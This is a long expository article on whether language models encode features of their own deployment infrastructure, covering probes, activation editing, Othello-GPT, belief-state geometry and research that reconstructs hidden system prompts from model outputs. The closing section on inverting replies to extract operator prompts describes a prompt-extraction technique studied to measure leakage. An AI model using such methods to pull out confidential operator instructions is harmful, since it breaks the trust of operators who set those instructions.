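# Whether language models represent features of their own computational infrastructure

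## The hidden parts of a deployed model, and how to test whether a network represents them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece using probabilities it computes from the preceding text. Nearly all current models share one design, the transformer. Someone who uses a model through a chat product sees only the conversation, but each reply also involves instructions from the operator, stored intermediate results, reasoning hidden from the user, and separate programs that screen the conversation or decide which model will answer. Computational infrastructure means the parts, like these, that shape or carry out a deployed model's computation but do not appear in the text it produces.

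Can a network that learns from a transformer's outputs or internal numbers recover this machinery? And does a language model encode anything about the machinery it runs on? Both questions are harder to settle than they look, because a network can contain information about a feature without using it.

### From a question to a reply

When a user types "How long should I boil an egg?", the model receives a longer text. It usually opens with a system prompt, instructions from the developer or operator that the user does not normally see. Some products also keep memories, short notes about the user from earlier conversations, and insert them into the prompt. The software joins all of this into one sequence and cuts it into tokens, words or parts of words. Each token becomes a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers.

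The vectors pass through several dozen layers. At every layer, as Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, explains for readers from psychology, the network computes an internal state for each position in the sequence. This running state is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of neural networks, give the update that a standard layer makes to it. If h is the state on entry, then

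h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Every component adds to the state and none overwrites it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the state at any depth therefore equals the original token vector plus the sum of everything that earlier components wrote. The general name for the numbers that a network computes on the way is activations.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the keys at only that position and earlier ones, divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension, and turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the values in those proportions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position separately. In many layers of a mixture-of-experts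 model such as DeepSeek-V3, a collection of subnetworks called experts replaces the MLP, and a gate picks a few experts for each token, a process called expert routing.

After the last layer, the state at the final position yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the software stores them in the KV cache. The cache avoids a great deal of recomputation and, apart from rounding, does not change the output.

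Many models also write reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models*, a reply may involve from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Developers pay for these tokens, which also take up room in the model's context window, but can get only a summary of them. In one sample response on that page, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. A model can also carry an intermediate result only in its activations, which hides it more thoroughly than writing it in reasoning tokens.

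The programs surrounding the model include safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests, replies or both. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) gives OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard as examples; both sort text into categories such as self-harm or hate speech, and block or flag violations. Classifiers can also redirect requests to another model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that moves a user's request from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, when a classifier fires. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions on average triggered any safeguard.

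A model router chooses which model will handle a request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and any explicit request from the user. OpenAI continues to train the router on signals such as users switching models manually. *RouterWise* (2026) describes a simple rule in which the router scores the prompt for each candidate model, subtracts a price assigned to that model, and forwards the prompt to the model with the highest result. The forwarded prompt may contain no record of this choice.

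### The conjecture that models come to model transformers

A conjecture from June 2026 offers a common reason why a model might represent these parts. It starts from Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model came to encode the state of the board, which never appears in the data but determines which moves can follow, so encoding it helps with prediction. By the same reasoning, a model trained on human writing should come to encode traits of the writers that shape what they write. Language models now produce a growing share of the training text, especially in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Transformers are therefore among the hidden causes of the data, and a model that predicts their text well might come to encode how they work.

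The conjecture covers seven parts of a deployed model: static system prompts, attention mechanisms, hidden reasoning, memory systems, expert routing, safety classifiers and model routers. It requires only a loose collection of partial rules that approximate how these parts affect the text, not a faithful copy of any of them.

The predicted effects of training on a deployed model's outputs differ for each hidden part. If a company uses the same system prompt in millions of conversations, all the replies share a slant, and a later model trained on them might behave as though the prompt were still there. Each user's memories would average out as noise, but the general effect of having memories might survive. A model without experts could still divide its knowledge into regions that resemble them. A model that had absorbed the effects of a router might do worse on easy questions even without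 a router.

The evidence for this is anecdotal and comes from chats and private research. For instance, one open model with no system prompt kept bringing up kittens in danger, and some Claude models referred to system-prompt content that did not exist. There was no control condition, and both observations have more ordinary explanations. A model can repeat phrases from fine-tuning examples that explicitly included the prompt, and language models often invent details.

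The analogy with Othello is weaker for some parts than for others. The state of the board determines which moves are legal, so every game contains a lot of information about it. A system prompt may affect some replies strongly and others hardly at all. The KV cache is the extreme case, since the text is the same with or without it, so a network that receives only text cannot learn whether the cache exists. How much a network could learn about a part depends on the trace that part leaves in the data, which has to be measured separately for each part. No published study appears to test directly whether a language model represents classifiers or routers.

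### Four claims about one hidden instruction

Saying that a network "models" its machinery combines several claims that need different evidence. To separate them, suppose an operator instructs a model, in its system prompt, to keep every reply under a hundred words.

The limit is *recoverable* if someone can train an outside network to infer it from the model's outputs or activations. This would be easy with a few hundred replies to learn from, and counting words would work about as well, but it would be the outside network that had learned the limit.

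It is *represented* if the model's activations encode it in a form that later computation could read. For example, halfway through a reply, the residual stream might differ consistently between conversations with the limit and those without it, even when the visible text so far is identical.

A feature is *used* if changing the network's encoding of it changes the model's behaviour as predicted. For example, if the system prompt limits replies to a hundred words, weakening the encoding of that limit should make replies run longer, even though the limit is still in the prompt.

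The model can *report* the limit if it answers correctly when asked whether one applies. A single correct answer is weak evidence, because operators often set such limits and the model could guess. The answer would also have to change when the instruction changes.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A model might represent a limit of ten thousand words, but if no reply comes near that length, an outside network could not recover the limit from the replies. A model could also obey the hundred-word limit through an encoding that it never uses when answering questions about its own instructions. The example is easy because the instruction is in the model's input, whereas the conjecture concerns a later model that trains on the short replies and never sees the instruction.

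### Probes and what they need to beat

The usual test of whether a network represents a feature is a probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train on the network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. A linear probe computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the activation vector, W and b are the numbers that the probe learns, and ŷ is its prediction. For classification, g usually turns the raw scores into probabilities; for regression it leaves them alone. To look for the word limit, one would collect activations from conversations with and without it, fit W and b on some of them and measure accuracy on the rest.

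*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) applies the method to a feature of a model's own processing, namely how far the model has got through its reasoning. The study divides each reasoning trace into ten equal parts and trains linear probes to predict which part a token belongs to from the activations at that token. The probes pick up a signal, although it weakens on longer traces. The study uses only linear probes because a more powerful probe, in this or any other study, might compute the answer itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

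*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this danger. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model, to identify parts of speech. They also built a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. These tags contain no grammatical information, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. The measure, called selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

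| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate, but the control scores show that the large MLP could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising. On a second task, predicting the grammatical parent of each word, an MLP probe was slightly more accurate on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

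Selectivity is an imperfect measure because a high score on the control task may reflect the activations as much as the probe. The random tags still depend on which word is present, and activations encode word identity well. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that had appeared highly selective in other tests scored 74.48% on a control task of this type, which would have made it look like the least selective of all.

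A good control has to target the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will let a model recover the answer. Transplants of earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. The study therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

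When probing for hidden infrastructure, the text is the most worrying shortcut. A system prompt affects the words of the reply, and the activations encode those words, so a probe could detect the prompt using only information that is also available to anyone who reads the reply. A baseline classifier that sees only the text controls for this. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both such a classifier and the score from always guessing the most common label.

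The comparison also depends on which text the classifier reads. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a classifier that reads only the prompt with probes that predict a model's decision whether to intervene. The probes do only modestly better than the classifier before the model reasons but much better afterwards, which indicates that information about the decision arises during the reasoning. That information may not be hidden, though, because a classifier that read the written reasoning might also predict the decision.

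Even a well-controlled probe can detect a feature that the network never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with a network that had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe on the network's activations still detected it well above chance. The effect was weaker in networks with smaller internal vectors, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain irrelevant details.

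The same thing happened with real language. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe still identified tense in one of their networks with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Training on an equally large sample of mixed tenses gave 82.9%. Most of the improvement over guessing came from word vectors that already contained tense information before training. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63% with either training set.

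A failed probe is not conclusive either, because the network may encode the feature in a form that the probe cannot read. Researchers must also define a property before they can look for it, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out. If a network represented its own infrastructure in terms that no engineer would choose, a probe for the engineer's terms could miss that representation.

### Changing the activations

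To find out whether a network uses what it represents, researchers change the activations and watch the behaviour. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes several ways to do this. Amnesic probing removes the feature. If w is the direction that a probe has found, the edited activation is

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which is the original with its component along w taken out. Activation patching runs the network on one input, copies part of its activations, and puts them in the corresponding place while the network processes another input. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction, h̃ = h + αv, to push the feature up or down. In the invented case of the word limit, one could remove its direction, or patch in activations from a conversation without the limit, and see whether the replies grow longer.

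A change in behaviour after such an edit is better evidence that the network uses the information than any probe score, though removing one direction may damage neighbouring features and steering may push several at once. If behaviour doesn't change, the network may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Even with these limits, interventions have already cast doubt on some findings from probes. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports that linear probes can decode whether a model's reasoning is correct, but pushing activations along the directions they find does not consistently improve the reasoning.

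*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) shows how far the four claims can diverge within a single case. It compares how language models process their own text with how they process text by other models. The study measured entropy, the spread of a model's probabilities for the next token, which is low when the model strongly favours one continuation. Each of five post-trained models had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's, so an observer who can see those probabilities has a clue to whose text the model is reading.

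The model also represents the entropy of its output. When the researchers sorted activations from the 21st layer by entropy and averaged them in groups, the averages formed an ordered curve. However, moving activations along that curve barely changed the output's entropy, so the model seems to make little use of this encoding. The activations also encode a related quantity, surprise, which is how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's earlier predictions. Changing that encoding did change the output's entropy.

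G. and Lindsey found that models can report, when asked, that someone else has written the beginning of their reply. They do this through a mechanism separate from the encoding of surprise that affects their ordinary output, and it becomes active only just before the model answers. An experimenter who only questioned the models would therefore have learned nothing about that encoding, even if the answers were correct.

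Models also fail to report what they represent. In Laubrock's study of six open models and their post-trained versions, probes could distinguish human-written from AI-written German texts, and so could simple classifiers that counted words and phrases. The models' own answers did not separate the two and often ranked them in the wrong order. Post-training made these answers worse on average, but it fixed a similar failure on another task, judging whether statements containing a negation were true. Several base models did poorly on that task even though probes could read the truth almost perfectly from their activations. In pilot work with commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified at most 7% and 14% of their own chat messages as AI-written.

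## Board games and hidden Markov processes: what a predictor learns about the source of its data

The conjecture that language models represent their own infrastructure is based on an analogy with Othello-GPT, which learned to encode the board. Outsiders can't easily test the conjecture on a commercial chat model because they don't know what infrastructure it runs on. With a board game, or an artificial process with a few hidden states, the experimenter knows the hidden cause exactly and can compute it for every sequence.

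### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one of the player's existing discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of many other discs, which may have changed several times. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wrote each game as a list of the squares played and trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next square. They did not give the network the rules, a board, or any information about which squares were neighbours.

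After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second version, trained on a much smaller collection of championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, from the training data. The retrained network made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time.

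Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% they managed on an untrained network. A small MLP probe reduced the error to 1.7%. The same kind of probe never got below 25.4% on an untrained network, so it could not have been working out the board by itself.

The next experiment tested whether the network uses this encoding. To flip a disc, the researchers adjusted the activations at the latest move in small steps,

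x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where x is the activation vector, α is the step size, and L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board. They repeated this in successive layers, because later layers otherwise restored part of the original board. If the altered board allowed N legal moves, they compared these with the network's top N predictions and counted both the missing moves and the wrong ones. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards were unlike anything in the training data, so the network could not have been matching them to remembered positions.

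The linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong categories. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes trained on these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white. The same disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a direction that separates the two does not separate black from white across all turns. Adding a multiple of the new direction to the residual stream flipped a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors. A search for infrastructure could fail in the same way if a network encoded, say, whether the current reply came from the same model as the previous one, but the probe was trained to identify models by name.

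Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy in an unsupervised test, and that the models' board features were very similar. The result therefore does not depend on one architecture.

Researchers who examined the network's individual neurons in 2024 found many narrow rules for computing the board. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and pushes the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it misfires when B4 or C4 belongs to the wrong player, so later layers have to correct the mistake. Another 610 neurons each detect, almost perfectly, arrangements of discs that make one particular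 move legal. The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT is a "bag of heuristics", a large number of independent rules that are each right most of the time, though they could not rule out that it also uses a more compact algorithm.

The structure of a transformer gives a reason to expect something like this. A person would update the previous board after each move. In a transformer, the finished board for one move exists only in the upper layers, where the lower layers processing the next move cannot read it. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board move by move would require as many layers as there are moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves. They also found that from about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Even so, editing the network's representation of the board late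 in the game changed the predicted moves correctly, with 0.112 errors on average. The network seems to work out the legal moves in several ways, one of which uses the board.

### Belief states

A list of Othello moves determines the board completely, but a chat model's replies give only clues to its system prompt. The best a predictor can do is assign probabilities to the possible prompts and revise these probabilities, called its belief state, as the text continues.

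Suppose that a hidden prompt is either A or B, with equal odds, and that at each step a certain word appears with probability 0.3 under A and 0.1 under B. If the word appears once, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | word) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75

A second occurrence raises the probability of A from 0.75 to 0.9. Each occurrence triples the odds in favour of A, and each step without the word multiplies them by 7/9.

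| Observed so far | Probability of A | Probability that the word comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| One step without the word | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| The word once | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The word twice | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| The word three times | 0.96 | 0.29 |

Training rewards the predictions in the last column. A network that always predicted 0.2 would be right on average but would do worse than one that adjusted its prediction to the evidence. To adjust correctly, a network needs the information in the middle column or something equivalent.

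In this example the prompt stays the same throughout. A hidden Markov model is a more general source of data, in which the hidden state can change at every step. For each token x, a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then after observing x it becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

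where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the new probabilities add up to one. The prompt example is the special case in which the matrix for the word has 0.3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Othello is an extreme case too, because the belief is always certain and so amounts to the board itself.

### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether transformers learn belief states when nothing in their training mentions them (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024). Their main example was Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three possible tokens. A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new token moves the point according to the update rule, which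 has a fixed formula for each of the three tokens. Because the same three formulas apply repeatedly, the points that an ideal predictor can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. They then ran it on every possible input, recorded the 64 numbers in its final residual stream at each position, and calculated the correct belief state for the same input. They used a linear probe, an ordinary regression, to predict the belief states from the activations. The plotted predictions reproduced the fractal, with fine detail in the right places.

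A regression from 64 numbers to three could produce an impressive picture by accident, so Shai and colleagues checked the result in three ways. They repeated the regression at several stages of training and found that the fractal emerged gradually, as the network's predictions improved. They also fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, with similar results. Finally, they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the target points the same but broke their link with the activations. The regression then placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

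With Mess3, one can calculate the belief state from the next-token probabilities, so the network might have encoded only those probabilities. A second process, which avoids this ambiguity, repeatedly produces two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal predictor of this process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. The distances between the network's encodings of these states closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched the distances between the next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The regression recovered the whole pattern only from all the layers together.

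Training on the next token can preserve distinctions that do not affect the next token, because they may affect a later one, which the network would predict badly if it had discarded the information. This matters for infrastructure because an instruction may have no effect on most of a conversation and a large effect at the end.

Shai and colleagues showed that the network represents the beliefs, but they did not intervene to test whether it uses them or look for the mechanism that updates them. Their processes had three to five hidden states and at most three tokens. Natural language would have far more hidden states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a network could hold its beliefs only in compressed form, and nobody knows what the compression would discard. A linear encoding is also not mathematically necessary, since a transformer built by hand predicts the bit process perfectly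 without one. But *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that networks other than transformers also learn a linear encoding. It describes the belief geometry as independent of architecture and interprets attention as moving information to build that geometry.

### Belief states in full-sized language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to six open language models of up to nine billion parameters. None of the models had trained on the processes used, and the researchers designed three of the four families of hidden Markov models for the study. Each prompt contained only a sequence of 20,000 letters, such as F, Q and V, from one of 40 processes, so a model had to work out both how the process behaved and which state it was in. Predictions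 improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

Linear probes on the later part of each sequence recovered the belief state with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the process and the model, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs scored very low. The researchers also checked whether the probed beliefs could be calculated from the next-token probabilities. In two of the families, the activations contained clearly more information about the beliefs than those probabilities could provide. In Mess3, where beliefs and next-token probabilities are equivalent, the activations contained no extra information, as expected.

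The main advance on the earlier work was that Balcells and colleagues intervened on the encoded belief, replacing it at the last ten positions with a different one. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the model's predictions shifted to those the new belief implied, about as accurately as the unmodified model predicted the original sequence. Inserting a random belief did not produce the target predictions. The models therefore use the encoding to predict the next token. It is unresolved whether they also use the part of the encoding that matters only for later tokens, because changing a belief usually changes the next-token probabilities too.

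Some results were weaker in the smallest model, and the processes were chosen for their low randomness and because the models predicted them well. Even under these favourable conditions, the models did not use everything they represented. In most cases, a simple readout trained on the activations predicted the sequence better than the model's own output did. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found a similar gap in commercial models, which did not reach perfect accuracy on tasks that required applying a structure from the prompt, even with very strong hints.

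### Which hidden features are worth tracking

These results suggest a rule for infrastructure. Let z be a hidden feature, such as a system prompt or a router's choice. If

P(future text | past text, z) = P(future text | past text)

for every value of z, then knowing z would not improve any prediction, and training on text gives a network no reason to track it. If the two sides differ, the size of the difference sets a limit on the reward. In the example with prompts A and B, a predictor that knew the prompt from the start would save about 0.05 bits on the first step, out of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether the word will appear. A feature with such a small effect has to compete for space with everything else that helps prediction.

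The past text must also contain some evidence of z. If a prompt affects only the last sentence of a conversation, a predictor can't detect the prompt until that sentence begins. Before then, it can only assign some probability to the prompt being there.

A network learns features that vary between samples differently from features that stay constant. When some conversations use prompt A and others use B, the network has to infer the prompt from each conversation, and its activations should differ depending on the evidence. Shai and colleagues make the same argument about users, whom they treat as separate sources within the training data. A model has to infer both the user and the current state of the conversation. If all the conversations use prompt A, there is nothing to infer, and the network can store in its weights that the word appears with probability 0.3. A probe would find no activation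 that separates A from B, because the network never encountered B, but the prompt would still have changed the network's behaviour. A company's fixed system prompt is closer to this second case, at least for a later model that trains only on that company's transcripts. In a mixture of transcripts from many sources, the prompt varies again, and the network would benefit from recognising which company's product a transcript came from.

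The two sides of the equation are always equal for the KV cache, because it leaves the text unchanged. But if a cache discarded or rounded some entries heavily enough to change the text, a network could in principle learn its effects.

Even a perfect predictor need not learn the mechanism that generates its data. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and Shai and colleagues expect transformers to learn the belief states of the smallest one. Two system prompts that always lead to the same replies would therefore count as one state. This limits what can be recovered of a prompt's wording from replies, and it applies even more to expert routing, where many internal arrangements could produce the same text.

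The rule describes an ideal predictor, and real networks depart from it in both directions. They sometimes retain useless details, as Ravichander and colleagues showed with the irrelevant letter c. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) study how this happens during training in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They divide the training signal for a feature at a given position into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next token. Pre-caching comes from later positions that read the feature through attention. Circuit sharing arises because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation it learned because it was useful in one place also runs where it is not.

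### Good predictions from a poor model of the source

Networks also leave out parts of the source that they should track according to the rule. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a system with finitely many states and fixed rules, a model that is always right about which tokens may come next has recovered every legal sequence. Being almost always right guarantees much less. The paper's example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

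Their main experiment used taxi routes in Manhattan. The researchers trained transformers on lists of directions between pairs of intersections, then tested them on new pairs. Nearly every turn that the models predicted was legal, and linear probes recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The models therefore passed the usual tests of whether they had learned the map, but they did worse on another. Two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. The model trained on shortest routes passed this test in only about 10% of cases, and the best model, trained on random walks, in about 50%. The researchers also reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's directions, and it had streets running in impossible directions and crossing above one another.

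Small disturbances exposed the problem in the shortest-route model, which completed 99% of its trips legally, but only 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones. The random-walk model still completed 97% when they replaced half of its turns. Similarly, the Othello network trained on random games passed the tests, while the one trained on championship games failed. Expert games and shortest routes cover only a small part of the possible states, so a network can predict them well with rules that fail in other states. Transcripts from a deployed model might be just as narrow if a system prompt or router rarely changes.

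Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network relies on the supposed hidden state when it learns something new. Their method, the inductive bias probe, examines the network's answers rather than its activations. For Othello, they gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on a few labeled games, and looked at its answers for other games. A network that relies on the board state should give the same answer for any two games that end in the same position, and often different answers for games that end in different positions. On the first measure, the pre-trained transformer scored 0.703 out of 1, and one that learned the task from scratch scored 0.708. On the second, the pre-trained transformer did worse, scoring 0.624 against 0.843.

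In the same study, researchers trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. The formulas they found were nonsense, such as a cosine of a cosine of one planet's mass, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

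These results are consistent with the interventions on Othello-GPT, because a network may use its encoding of the board to choose moves and still not draw on it when learning an unrelated labelling. Work by Vafa and colleagues suggests that it may draw instead on information about which moves are legal. When they fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board, its boards were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones, so the network had recovered enough of the board for its original task. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which extends the study of belief states to interacting agents, describes its approach as complementary to tests of this kind, because that approach specifies the hidden process in advance and checks whether the network has learned it.

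Rofin and colleagues traced the weakness of the network's Othello board representation to the training signal. Squares that currently affect which moves are legal receive a direct signal, while the encoding of other squares depends on pre-caching and circuit sharing. Over all of training, the combined influence on their scale was 12.1 to 19.1 for the first kind of square and 4.4 to 10.1 for the second (95% confidence intervals), so the network encodes the second kind less accurately. By analogy, a language model should encode a system prompt best where the prompt is about to change the next word, and a probe that averages over whole conversations could miss that encoding.

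*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains the failure with planets differently. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together, and it did so only roughly. A linear readout of position from its token vectors had an R² of about 0.86, too poor for calculating distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to its training inputs to stop errors from building up.

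What the new network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100, it encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). This matches Kepler's description of an orbit, which is correct but leaves out gravity. With only the last two positions, the network could not fit an ellipse as easily, and it encoded the forces with an R² of about 0.999. The version that encoded ellipses made better long-range predictions. Liu and colleagues used a simpler set of orbits and relied on linear probes, so they have not shown that their force-encoding network would pass the inductive bias test. But they did show that a network can miss the mechanism because another accurate description of the data suits the task better.

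Similarly, a language model reading a long conversation could predict the effects of a hidden prompt by continuing the tone and vocabulary of the earlier replies, without encoding the prompt separately. This would still satisfy the conjecture, which requires only partial rules about how infrastructure affects text. An experimenter could test whether a model tracks the prompt by changing the prompt midway through a conversation and leaving the earlier replies in view. A model that only continued the existing style would adapt slowly, whereas one that tracked the prompt could switch as soon as the new replies gave it enough evidence.

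## Recovering a system prompt from a model's replies

A language model can learn to track a hidden prompt only if the text contains enough evidence of it. Research on language model inversion measures how much evidence there is by training a separate network, an inversion model, to reconstruct the prompt from the language model's output.

### Inversion as a learning problem

Let x be a hidden prompt and Y = (y₁, …, yₙ) the replies that a model gives under it. Researchers take a large set of known prompts, run the model on each one, and save the prompts together with the outputs. They then train the inversion model to make

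−log P(x | Y; θ)

as small as possible on average, where θ stands for its weights, and test it on prompts that it has not seen.

The earlier example with prompts A and B applied Bayes' rule word by word, and the same rule applies to whole replies. If the replies are independent samples, the comparison between two candidate prompts, a and b, is

log [P(a | Y) / P(b | Y)] = log [P(a) / P(b)] + Σ log [P(yᵢ | a) / P(yᵢ | b)]

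The first term on the right reflects how common each prompt is, which the network learns from its training set. If a is the true prompt, each reply adds evidence equal, on average, to the KL divergence between the distributions of replies that a and b produce. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only if the two are identical. If they are identical, no number of replies can distinguish the prompts, and the best guess is the more common one.

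Studies score the reconstructions in several ways. Exact match is the percentage of prompts that the network reproduces perfectly. BLEU measures overlap in short runs of words and token F1 measures overlap in single tokens, both on a scale up to 100. Cosine similarity compares embeddings, which are vectors that another network produces to represent the meaning of each text.

### From one set of probabilities

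In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied how much of a prompt can be recovered from the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. As a first check, they replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages and compared the probabilities at later positions before and after the change. Far from the replaced word, the probabilities of likely tokens barely changed, but small differences persisted among the unlikely ones.

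The main experiment used 2.33 million instructions, each limited to 64 tokens. The inversion model was T5-base, an older language model with 222 million parameters, in which an encoder processes the input and a decoder generates the output. It recovered 26.6% of unseen prompts to Llama-2 7B exactly, with a BLEU score of 59.2. For the chat version of Llama-2, the figures were 23.4% and 58.3.

A similar network that received one sampled reply from the chat model, without any probabilities, scored 25.6 on BLEU and recovered no prompt exactly. A reply is one draw from the model's distribution, whereas the list describes the whole distribution for that step. The clues are spread across the list, and reconstruction remained poor until the network given the list had nearly all of the 32,000 probabilities. Names were especially difficult to recover. One reconstruction replaced a question about John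 Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* with a similarly structured question about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

### From many replies

Commercial services usually withhold the full list of probabilities, so *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) uses only text. Its network, output2prompt, receives 64 replies to the same prompt, encodes each one separately, and uses them all to reconstruct the prompt. After training on 30,000 prompts from the same collection of instructions, it recovered 21.1% of prompts exactly for Llama-2 Chat and 41.0% for the base model. For the chat model, using 64 replies worked about as well as using one complete list of probabilities.

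Increasing the number of replies from 64 to 256 raised BLEU only from 56.8 to 57.7. By Bayes' rule, more independent replies should keep adding evidence unless the remaining candidate prompts are equivalent, so the plateau may partly reflect the limits of a network trained on 64 replies.

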